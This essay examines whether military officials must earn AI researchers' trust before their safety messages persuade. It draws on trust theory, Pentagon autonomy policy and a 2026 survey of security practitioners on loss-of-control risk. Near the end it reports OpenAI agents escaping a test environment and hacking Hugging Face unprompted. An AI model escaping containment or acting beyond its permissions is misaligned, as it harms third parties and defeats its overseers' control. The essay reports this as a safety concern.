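# Trust between military officials and AI researchers, and whether safety messages depend on it

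## The idea that military officials could promote AI safety

Military officials could urge AI researchers to build safer systems. Armed forces buy AI, use it in dangerous places and fund some of the research behind it, so they have their own reasons to care whether it works. Many researchers, however, distrust armed forces. This has led to the view that officials must earn researchers' trust before what they say about safety will have much effect.

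Suppose an army colonel tells a machine-learning conference that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are too unreliable to deploy in the field. Even if she is right, some people in the audience will want to see her test results, and others will wonder what her goals are and whether they want to help her achieve them. Whether any of them goes on to work on reliability depends partly on her evidence and partly on what they think of her.

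Something close to this has happened. Craig Martell, then chief digital and AI officer at the US Department of Defense, complained that language models "speak authoritatively, so we just believe them", and said that this made him afraid. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, he also promised a list of uses for such models, with criteria for what would be acceptable. He said a chatbot that advises personnel on a new battlefield technology needs to be right 99.999 percent of the time. A researcher could reasonably read that as a sound engineering demand that would also benefit civilian users. She could also reasonably conclude from the word "battlefield" that he wanted AI researchers to help the military fight better.

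The colonel and Martell both count as military officials, a term that covers serving officers and the civilian leaders of defence ministries. Retired officers are a separate group because they can speak more freely and commit only themselves. An AI researcher is anyone who develops or studies AI methods in a university or a company. Surveys often also include software engineers, whose views may differ. A safety message is a public or private statement that urges researchers to make systems safer or more beneficial to society, or warns them of a hazard. Most of the evidence on how researchers respond to such messages from officials comes from the United States, and it may not hold for researchers whose country's army has a different history or reputation.

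### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

The colonel's difficulty is one instance of a problem that Seth Baum set out in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). Besides working out what a safe design looks like, someone has to get researchers to use it, and Baum wrote about how to do that. He used "beneficial AI" to mean AI that is safe and good for society. In his judgement, the AI field at the time focused mainly on making systems more capable and gave little thought to their effects on society.

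He divided the available remedies into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures come from outside the research community, usually as government regulations or institutional policies. They include constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and incentives, which make certain designs more or less rewarding. All of them rest on the assumption that researchers do not want to choose beneficial designs, since the measures would otherwise be unnecessary. They therefore require some way to check compliance and punish violations. Intrinsic measures are meant to lead researchers to prefer beneficial designs, so that enforcement is unnecessary.

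Baum thought that earlier work had dwelt on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much. His main reason was that people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs mostly succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them, because owners accept the reason for them. Other rules provoke resentment, and a few may increase the conduct they forbid. Baum's example is a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States, which some people expect would lead to more flag burning as a protest against government repression. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of work on the safety of human-level AI, summarises his argument and applies it to researchers, who may look for ways around a safety rule they resent. Incentives can meet resistance too. American environmentalists have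 long proposed pollution taxes in the hope that industry would mind them less than bans, but industry has largely managed to avoid the taxes as well.

These examples show that backfire is possible, but not how often it would happen among AI researchers. The flag-burning case is a guess about a ban that the country has never adopted, and Baum borrowed from environmental protection and similar fields because hardly anyone had studied the promotion of beneficial AI directly. Legal scholars also disagree about how far to believe such stories. *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire* gathers several, including a claim that federal action on coal-burning power plants would leave some populous areas with a worse environment than no policy at all, and it disputes part of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had written about self-defeating regulation. A modest claim is still plausible: a rule that researchers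 think sensible needs less policing than one they think stupid or hostile. Anyone who wants safety rules therefore has a reason to care what researchers think, and so who talks to them.

Baum's intrinsic measures include social norms within the research community, stigma attached to harmful designs, and messages framed so that beneficial AI appeals to their audience. He also suggests using respected messengers, because developers are more likely to listen to them. Other researchers are the obvious candidates. In January 2015, leading AI researchers from industry and academia signed an open letter that called for research into making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, as Galef (2015) reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. A researcher who read that letter would have recognised the names on it, an advantage that a military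 official lacks.

In his summary of the paper, Baum refers to respected messengers in general and does not mention officers. Everitt, Lea and Hutter do mention the military in their account of his proposals, but as an "ally", alongside car manufacturers. They describe an ally as an organisation that wants safe AI and that researchers wish to satisfy because it can offer them funding and research opportunities.

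An ally of this kind influences researchers differently from a respected messenger. A researcher who makes her system more reliable because a defence agency will pay for it must trust the agency to pay, but she need not believe what it says about hazards. Everitt, Lea and Hutter list the use of allies among the intrinsic approaches, yet a grant with a safety condition looks very like an incentive imposed from outside, and her interest in safety may end when the grant does. A researcher whom the colonel has persuaded will go on caring about reliability in work that no military funds. The claim that trust must come first is therefore about persuasion, and it applies much less to an official who writes safety into a contract.

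### What a military would bring as a messenger

One reason for AI researchers to listen to military officials about safety is that officials have seen systems fail. An army uses its equipment in dust and bad weather, with tired operators, against an enemy who is trying to make it go wrong. CNA (2019), a research organisation that works closely with the US Navy, describes AI safety in those terms, as a matter of civilian casualties, fratricide (killing one's own side by mistake) and accidental escalation that leads to conflict between states. It separates these dangers from the ethical questions that tend to dominate debate about military AI, and points out that the two call for different experts. University researchers seldom see failures of this sort, so an official who could describe them in detail would be telling them something new.

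But experience of failure does not make an institution careful. CNA (2018) warned that militaries may concentrate on developing a capability and overlook what they need to use it safely. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a harsher criticism. It argues that a shift in how much risk people will accept is weakening long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe and insecure for military use. On this view, the defence world has a safety tradition worth passing on to AI researchers but may be abandoning it. A researcher who has read this criticism could fairly ask whether a military official who promotes AI safety represents that tradition or the move away from it.

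A military also has money. Arun Seraphin and Wilson Miles, in *Toward a Balanced Approach*, an article on bringing the military, policy and technical communities together, note that the Pentagon has named AI a critical technology area for extra attention and investment. The Pentagon can also refuse to buy. If its contracts included Martell's criteria, a supplier would have to meet them whatever its engineers thought of him. Spending gives people a reason to listen to an official, because it shows what the institution will pay for, but it also gives them grounds for suspicion. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers, and described the funding as a form of "enlistment". Someone who shares that opinion will see a safety message from the same department as an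 attempt to recruit them.

Military officials also have some standing to speak about AI security. Defence ministries have a direct interest in it because many military uses of AI depend on hardware and software that adversaries cannot break into. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has argued that the national security community has "a key role to play" in shifting the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. It recommended talks between militaries to reduce the risk of accidental conflict as weapons and command systems become more automated. It also posed strategic questions meant to help the defence community contribute to safe and controllable AI. The EFF's recommendation carries more weight because a civil-liberties organisation has no evident reason to favour the Pentagon.

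People more often argue that researchers should advise the military. An article from CNAS (2018), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, appeared after Google withdrew from a military project that roughly 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had petitioned against. It argued that armed forces would adopt AI in any case and would need talented researchers to keep them "on the right side of ethical lines". If that is right, an official who speaks about safety at an AI conference should also listen to the researchers there. The two arguments are compatible, since officials may know more about how systems fail in use and researchers more about why. But an official who says that the military needs moral guidance from researchers may find it awkward to offer them moral guidance too.

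### The argument in five premises

The claim that trust must come before safety messages can work rests on five premises.

1. Some officials have something true and useful to say about AI safety.
2. Many researchers distrust militaries.
3. Listeners discount a message from a speaker they distrust.
4. A military can do things that raise researchers' trust in it.
5. The trust gained would carry over to safety messages, and the military would deserve it.

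Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, since one well-informed official would be enough. If it were false, researchers would lose nothing by ignoring the military. It does not require officials to agree, and people who write for military institutions disagree, so a researcher who wanted to follow military advice would have to choose whose to follow. Martell asked for near-perfect accuracy, but Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should turn from the reliability of the model to how well it fits into a team of people and machines. Perry, in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Air Force Fellows programme, assesses language models for battlefield decision support by their character, competence and control, and finds "some serious contenders" among them.

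Premise 2 concerns what researchers think, so surveys can test it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked machine-learning researchers how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, and found little trust in national militaries. They did not ask whether respondents would believe an officer who said a model was unsafe, and a person might well oppose Pentagon control of AI but still believe its test reports.

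That possibility makes premise 3 harder to defend. Trust here means a willingness to depend on someone in a particular matter, based on a good opinion of their ability, benevolence and integrity. The colonel's audience may think she is very competent but dislike what she is competent at. How much they then discount her warning should depend on how much of it they must accept without being able to check it. They can repeat any tests she publishes, so her character hardly matters there, but if the results are secret, they have only her word. Even a warning that people half believe may lead someone to investigate. To show that trust must come first, the argument has to establish not only that distrust weakens the message but also that nothing else would work, such as public evidence or a colleague who vouches for what the colonel says.

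Premise 4 is another modest claim, but efforts to raise trust can have drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a survey in which AI practitioners who had worked with the Pentagon viewed it much more favourably than others did. The contact may have won them over, or people who already liked the Pentagon may have been more likely to take the work. The summary suggests another possibility, that repeated exposure made the work seem normal in spite of its ethical consequences. Some researchers fear the contact itself. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), an article addressed to the machine-learning community, predicts that a growing fusion of civilian and military research will have "devastating effects on research and trust in our field". Readers who agree would see a joint project meant to build trust as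 another reason for alarm.

Premise 5 joins two claims, and one could be true without the other. A researcher might learn from experience that a defence agency honours its contracts and lets her publish, yet still doubt that it is candid about the dangers of a model. Trust can also grow without being earned. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) writes that experts in the nuclear age could bend the word "stability" to whatever they needed, and he suspects that "safety" may serve the same purpose in AI. He advises people who hear a warning from an insider to ask how the insider got that position and who benefits from the claim. An official who calls a weapon safe may mean that it never hits the wrong target, while a researcher may count harm to the intended target as unsafe too. If she came to trust him without noticing this difference, he could persuade her more easily without informing her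 any better.

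## What trust between researchers and a military consists of

A researcher who says she distrusts the Pentagon may mean that she doubts its test results, expects it to break promises about how it will use her work, or thinks its goals are wrong. An official who hoped to earn her trust would need to know which, because evidence that resolves one doubt may not resolve the others.

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill imagines someone asking whether you trust greengrocers or schoolteachers. A sensible reply, she says, is "To do what?" She trusts one teacher she knows to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Many philosophers so treat trust as a three-part relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives Russell Hardin's version, in which A trusts B to do X.

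A researcher might trust a particular officer, an office or a whole department, and might trust them to tell the truth about a test, keep a promise or care about civilians. The claim that "researchers must trust the military first" is incomplete until someone specifies whom researchers must trust, and to do what.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most useful account of why one party trusts another comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and accepts the risk whether or not she can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A researcher who spends a year repairing a fault an officer described will lose that year if the fault never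 existed. She may lose more if the repaired system goes into a weapon she would have refused to build.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of what makes a person trustworthy and found that three characteristics kept recurring: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to others. Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without having to. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

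That definition requires principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, which matters a great deal for a military. A man who puts profit above everything else is consistent, but people who reject his principle will not credit him with integrity. Being predictable is not enough either. Mayer and colleagues mention the boss who always "shoots the messenger", whose staff don't bring him bad news because they know how he will react. They add that some people trust more readily than others, so two researchers may differ in how much they trust the same colonel before she has said anything.

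They built their model for two individuals in a workplace, and by benevolence they meant good will toward the truster. A researcher listening to an officer talk about AI safety worries about the people his systems might hurt, and rarely about whether he wishes her well, so here benevolence must also include good will toward those people.

It is also unclear whether a department can be trusted in the way a person can. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, argues that we can explain and justify much of how we deal with groups by asking only whether they are reliable, and that we lose little by doing so. She does not rule out that groups can be trustworthy as well as reliable. But if reliability is enough, a researcher deciding whether to work with the Pentagon can look at its record without asking whether it means well, though she would still want to ask that about the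 colonel.

### Reliance and trustworthiness

Annette Baier drew the distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). After a poisoning scare, we may still buy food from the local shop because we rely on the owner's concern for his profits. For Baier, trust is reliance on someone's good will, and it feels different from mere reliance when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he overslept one morning, but he would not have betrayed them.

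A researcher who expects the Pentagon to pay her because it needs her work is relying on it in this sense, and she would be annoyed if it cut the programme. But if an officer assured her that her software would only ever clear mines and then used it to choose targets, she would feel betrayed and would probably tell her colleagues.

Several philosophers think that Baier asked for too much. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel any good will toward us. In an earlier paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley proposed that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and will meet it, whatever their motive. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but refuse to rely on them to meet it. Hawley's account fits military promises better than Baier's, because a researcher can read what a general has committed himself to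 but can hardly inspect his motives. It also allows for people who neither trust nor distrust. A doctoral student who has never dealt with the armed forces may be one of them, and an official would approach her differently from someone the Pentagon had let down.

All of this concerns the truster's state of mind. Trustworthiness is a fact about the other party, and O'Neill thinks it should come first. She calls the aim of more trust "stupid", because we want more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. O'Neill thinks we should check whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Competence matches what Mayer and colleagues call ability, and honesty and reliability both belong under integrity, but her list leaves out good will.

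O'Neill objects to talk of "rebuilding" trust, because trust is given by other people. An institution can only deserve it and give outsiders evidence they can use. Publishing documents may not be enough. In *Which comes first*, an essay for the BBC, O'Neill notes that many people will not find the information, will find it obscure, or will be unable to tell whether to believe it. She is more impressed by a shop that takes back her socks without questions, because it has made itself vulnerable to her. Such an act is a costly signal, which a party with bad intentions would avoid sending.

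Trusting someone sometimes makes them more trustworthy, but that seems a poor reason for researchers to trust a defence ministry that has not yet earned it. Parents may lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible, but they are risking their own car. If the ministry misused a model, most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to take the risk.

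### Four cases

A researcher who takes a defence grant while distrusting the department that pays it is cooperating, which Mayer and colleagues distinguish from trusting. People can cooperate without trust when some outside control would punish deceit, when nothing important is at stake, or when the other side's own interests will lead it to do what they want. Her contract may guarantee payment and the right to publish, and the department may want the same result as she does. She needs trust only for matters the contract doesn't cover, such as what the department does with her published method ten years later. Counting grant-holders is therefore a bad way to measure how many researchers trust the military.

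Alternatively, the grant-holder may fully trust the programme manager who rings her each month, and her distrust of "the department" may have little effect on what she does. Similarly, O'Neill once heard a woman complain that she did not trust surgeons and, worse, that the hospital had postponed her operation. The woman presumably trusted her own surgeon but disliked surgeons in general.

A second researcher believes whatever a certain officer tells him about how systems perform, but he opposes the war she is fighting and disagrees with her about what the information should be used for. Hawley distinguishes trusting people to do things from trusting them to say what is true, and the researcher trusts the officer only in the second way. Whether he thinks she has integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, depends on which of her principles the matter at hand involves, because he accepts her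 principle of honesty but rejects another. If he can keep these two judgments separate, a military does not need to win over its critics before it warns them about a fault.

Someone may trust career officers but not the political appointees who command them. Here the difficulty is over B. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a post on a philosophy blog, observes that you can trust someone who trusts a person you distrust. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was refusing contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still praised the judgement of "our highly trained, professional troops", according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He was contrasting soldiers with autonomous weapons and did not say whom he distrusted, so the parallel is only partial.

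To a listener of this kind, an officer's warning is worth much more than her promise. She can vouch for a test she ran, but not for how the department will use a model after she moves to another post or a superior gives a lawful order she dislikes. Even if her integrity is perfect, her promise is weak because she lacks the power to keep it, which in the terms of the trust model is a lack of ability.

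In the last case, publicity films and a friendly spokesman have persuaded a researcher to trust a military body that does not deserve it. She would now act on almost anything the body told her. This would count as a success by the usual measures, because she would say in a survey that she trusts the body. But she is worse off than a sceptic, who would at least have checked. O'Neill warns that untrustworthy people hide the evidence or smother it in "glossy publicity". Baier wrote that conspiracy and exploitation also thrive on trust, so destroying it can be the right thing to do.

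### Which messages need which grounds

Mayer and colleagues did not settle which of the three grounds matters most in which situation. One way to find out for safety messages is to ask how a listener could come to regret believing one.

Suppose the colonel warns that a language model misreads radio reports when the enemy is jamming the signal. A listener who acts on her warning will regret it if she ran the tests badly or lied about them, so he needs to believe that she is competent and honest. Her good will matters only if the lack of it gives her a reason to lie. The psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley took much the same view in the 1950s, when they explained a speaker's credibility by expertise and the absence of a motive to lie, and experimenters have since tested how much each affects an audience. Her competence is also limited to what she knows about. Because she watched the model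 fail, the listener can rely on her report that it fails, but perhaps not on her explanation of the cause.

A promise about use is different, because an official can be expert and well-meaning and still break his word when a war starts. The listener needs him to have integrity and the power to deliver. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and an official's technical skill could not have answered that fear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that law and policy already barred such uses, and that at some level "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

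Even perfect honesty from Michael might not have resolved Amodei's concern. Michael was offering to follow the law, but Pirate Wires reported that Amodei thought the law had not "caught up" with some of the dangers. Integrity builds trust only when the listener accepts the principles being followed, so an official who always obeys the law will not reassure someone who thinks it permits too much.

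Suppose the colonel ends her talk by saying that soldiers and researchers both want AI that protects people, and invites the audience to help. No test can confirm this, so a listener has to believe that her good will extends to the people he has in mind, who may include civilians in the country she is fighting. Mayer and colleagues hypothesize that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as they get to know each other. If they are right, an appeal to common purpose is the worst message for an unfamiliar officer to begin with, and a technical warning is probably the best.

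In practice, a single talk may contain a warning, a promise and an appeal, and a listener may accept the warning and ignore the rest. Mayer and colleagues call the three grounds for trust separable, but one can still affect another. For example, someone who has watched a department break a promise may start to question its test reports as well.

### Whether officials trust researchers

Officials also have to decide how far to trust researchers. A detailed account of how a system failed in the field would interest an enemy, and an officer will not give it to someone who might leak it or use it to obstruct the programme.

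Michael's account of the dispute with Anthropic includes both fears. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president in January 2026, the company asked Palantir, the contractor through which the Pentagon used Claude, whether its AI had played a part in the raid. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael said it was shocking to realise that the department relied on Anthropic. According to Pirate Wires, he also believed that the company had leaked the contract negotiations to the press to recruit OpenAI's researchers and attract customers who disliked President Trump. He said in a podcast interview, quoted in *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic* (Gairola, 2026), that he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

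This is one side's account of a dispute with a company, and the alleged leak concerned contract talks, not military secrets. But it shows how researchers and officials can interpret the same conduct differently. Many researchers would think a careful developer should ask what its model had been used for, while an official planning the next operation may take the question as a hint that the supplier could pull out.

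Trust can be one-sided, though *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* argues that it then fails to work as it should. Safety messages provide a practical reason to agree. An official who fears that a researcher will leak test data will withhold it and share only his conclusion, so she has to take his word even though he did not trust her with the data.

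## What military officials have said about AI safety

Military officials mean several things by AI safety, and a researcher may agree with them about one and disagree about another. Some want AI that works reliably for soldiers. Some want a human to decide when to use force. Others worry about loss of control over advanced AI, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

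A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is unreliable. A drone that recognised tanks perfectly but attacked them without a human deciding to would be reliable, but no human would control its use of force. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might escape from a company's test environment even if it has no connection to weapons. Solving one of these problems can make another worse, since commanders may be more willing to let a drone act alone once it rarely makes mistakes.

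Premise 1, that some officials have something true and useful to say, can be true even if they disagree with each other. But researchers can act more easily on advice that officials agree on, so it matters which of these messages officials have sent, and to whom.

### Official principles and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020, after a consultation that included AI researchers, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its own AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must use judgement, stay answerable for what a system does, and take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. They must understand the system well enough to audit its data and design. They must define its uses and test throughout its life that it is safe, secure and effective in them. They must also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off if it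 occurs.

Much of what officials have said concerns reliability. A mine detector with defined uses is easier to test than a language model, whose users keep finding new uses for it. The requirement for an off switch is more relevant to the worry about loss of control, but it covers only systems the Pentagon deploys, and it helps only if someone notices the misbehaviour in time.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

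The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it set requirements but prohibited no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). How much human judgement it requires depends largely on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted. A commander who switches on an air-defence system and lets it shoot down incoming missiles has arguably exercised enough judgement by switching it on, even though nobody approves each shot.

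The 2023 version also required new weapons programmes to follow the department's ethical principles. Breaking Defense reported that it gave officials a full-page flowchart to work through before a programme could go ahead. But it contains no specific protocols for testing AI, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

A new version may have since replaced the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In late July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as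 semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change of policy could therefore remove the human decision without changing the machine. NOTUS reported that some congressional Democrats fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input.

The Pentagon does not seem to have withdrawn the 2020 principles. But weapons programmes have to follow them because the directive requires it, so the principles' practical effect depends partly on the update.

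NATO adopted six similar principles in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They too call for reliability, traceability, less bias and a way to switch a system off, and add that members must use AI lawfully. They do not require a human to approve each attack. The American and allied texts are broadly similar, but none addresses whether AI companies can keep control of the models they are developing.

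These texts also do not address researchers. The Department of Defense applies its directive to its own offices, services and agencies. A university researcher without a defence contract may never read it, and nothing in it requires her to change her work. An official could cite it to show her what the Pentagon requires of itself, but she could then ask whether the Pentagon meets those requirements.

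### The 2026 survey of practitioners

Officials' beliefs may differ from what their institutions have written down. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey was for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The questionnaire had about 70 questions, and the researchers kept the answers confidential.

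Only some of the 111 respondents were military officials. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government, and 47 percent of those had served in the Defense Department. That is about 45 people, including civilians and people who had since left. Others came from the State Department, the White House, the intelligence agencies or Congress, and some were academics or company experts. Retired generals took part, but the main results combine their answers with everyone else's.

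Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. More than 93 percent of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level abilities in every field, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

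The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has sometimes made these results sound more alarming than they are. The median respondent put the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years at 33 percent, so most thought it probably would not happen. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported instead that 33 percent of respondents expected it to happen, which confuses a probability with a share of people. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

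In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. Of these, 34 put the risk at or above that level, fewer than a third of everyone who took part.

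Forty-two people answered an optional section on cybersecurity, and 85 percent of them wanted oversight in place before AI agents reached expert-level cyber abilities, although most also thought that existing agents could already match human experts at particular tasks. While 93 percent supported some form of regulatory standard for AI cyber risks, they disagreed about what kind. The most popular choice, a mix of federal baselines and sector-specific rules, attracted 36 percent. None of the 42 was highly confident that people could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its assigned task in cyberspace.

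Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons, with 96 percent saying that only humans should decide whether to use them. Only 56 percent proposed a red line against AI that kills without human authorisation. The rest did not necessarily approve of such weapons, since they were choosing from a list of possible prohibitions and may have preferred another safeguard. Still, the result resembles Pentagon policy, which regulates autonomous weapons without forbidding them.

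The 111 respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, a result of 50 percent would have had a margin of error of about 9 points either way, or 15 points among the 42 who took the cyber section. These margins do not account for the likelihood that people worried about AI were more willing to take part. The Future of Life Institute also has its own position, having campaigned against developing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey can show that some people with long experience of national security fear losing control of AI, but it cannot establish what share of Pentagon officials do.

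But premise 1 requires them to know something useful as well as to be worried. An AI researcher learns little from a practitioner who puts the chance of losing control at 33 percent, because she may understand the systems better than he does and others in his field would say 15 or 75. His knowledge of his own institution may help her more. Several respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government could not evaluate AI independently, so officials had to take companies' claims on faith. A researcher who designs tests for AI systems would learn from this that officials need her work and perhaps why they have not used it.

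An anonymous survey answer is also not a safety message. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that support for regulation among the survey's respondents had not led to broad public calls for it. Researchers cannot question an anonymous official about his evidence, and he has not staked his reputation on his opinion.

### Speed and testing

Thirty-eight percent of respondents chose a middle course between speed of development and safety, while 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Pentagon policy puts more weight on speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, sent its senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

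Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues what people want it to. The judgement has some basis, because soldiers may die if an enemy fields a working system first. But many safety researchers believe that imperfect alignment could be catastrophic in a sufficiently capable system, so they would want to know which systems the judgement covers. A misaligned agent with access to military networks could do far more harm than a mildly misaligned program for ordering spare parts.

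Senior officials have continued to emphasise speed since then. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and told troops that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

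Shanahan has questioned whether rigorous testing is being sacrificed for rapid deployment, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reported from a BBC story. He once directed Project Maven, the military programme that Google left after its employees protested, so he would be hard to dismiss as an opponent of military AI. He saw failures in the Pentagon's early efforts to field AI, and he and Reiner write in their foreword that algorithms failed where the data were dirtiest, where testing fell short and when the stakes were highest.

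The Pentagon still requires testing of code written by AI. New rules from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect on 8 September 2026 and treat such code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code that people write, or similarly rigorous ones, and a human must approve any change to functions that matter for safety. Teams must record which models they used. The rules also recommend AI-assisted programming for its speed, so Davies evidently thinks the department can have both speed and rigorous testing.

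Whether the department can adopt AI both quickly and reliably depends on how much testing it can do. An army with enough skilled testers and good test ranges can move quickly and still find faults before its soldiers encounter them. Shanahan and Reiner think the government lacks this capacity, and many of the survey's respondents thought so too. If they are right, an official who asks for both speed and reliability will usually get speed, because a fault can go unnoticed for longer than a missed deadline.

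### Michael on misuse and loss of control

In June 2026 Michael said at a Washington Post event that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how their models could be weaponised. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported that Michael was concerned about what he called "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos model. This was a safety message from a serving official to the companies that employ many AI researchers, but it was about misuse. A model may obey its user perfectly and still be dangerous if the user is a criminal or a hostile state.

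Michael was much less receptive to a warning about loss of control. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligent AI. He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Two days later, at a defence industry conference in Washington, Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

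Michael gave two reasons. He thought the alarm had combined many separate fears, including fears of data centres and of change, in "one well-written tweet". He also argued that the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

Michael's first reason may explain why the posts drew more than 150 million views, but it does not show that Coxon was wrong, since people can spread a true warning for bad reasons. Michael's appeal to the market relies on an assumption that Coxon disputed when he complained that competition had pushed companies into a race. Cooperation between companies is a better answer. Two days after Michael spoke, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which would require companies to cooperate. Michael, who has led the Pentagon's efforts to adopt AI faster, did not propose a slowdown.

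Michael's June and September statements are consistent if AI is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. That view had become harder to hold in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. The agents caused harm with the same abilities that Michael worried an enemy could use as a weapon, but no enemy was directing them. IST's survey closed before the public learned of the incident, and Tkeshelashvili was sure that such incidents would have influenced the answers.

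Other serving officials may hesitate to contradict Michael. On the day Michael spoke, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," Trump replied, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. An officer who publicly agreed with Coxon would be disagreeing with both her commander-in-chief and the department's technology chief. This might help explain why practitioners voice such fears in a confidential survey but seldom at a conference, though many may share Michael's opinion.

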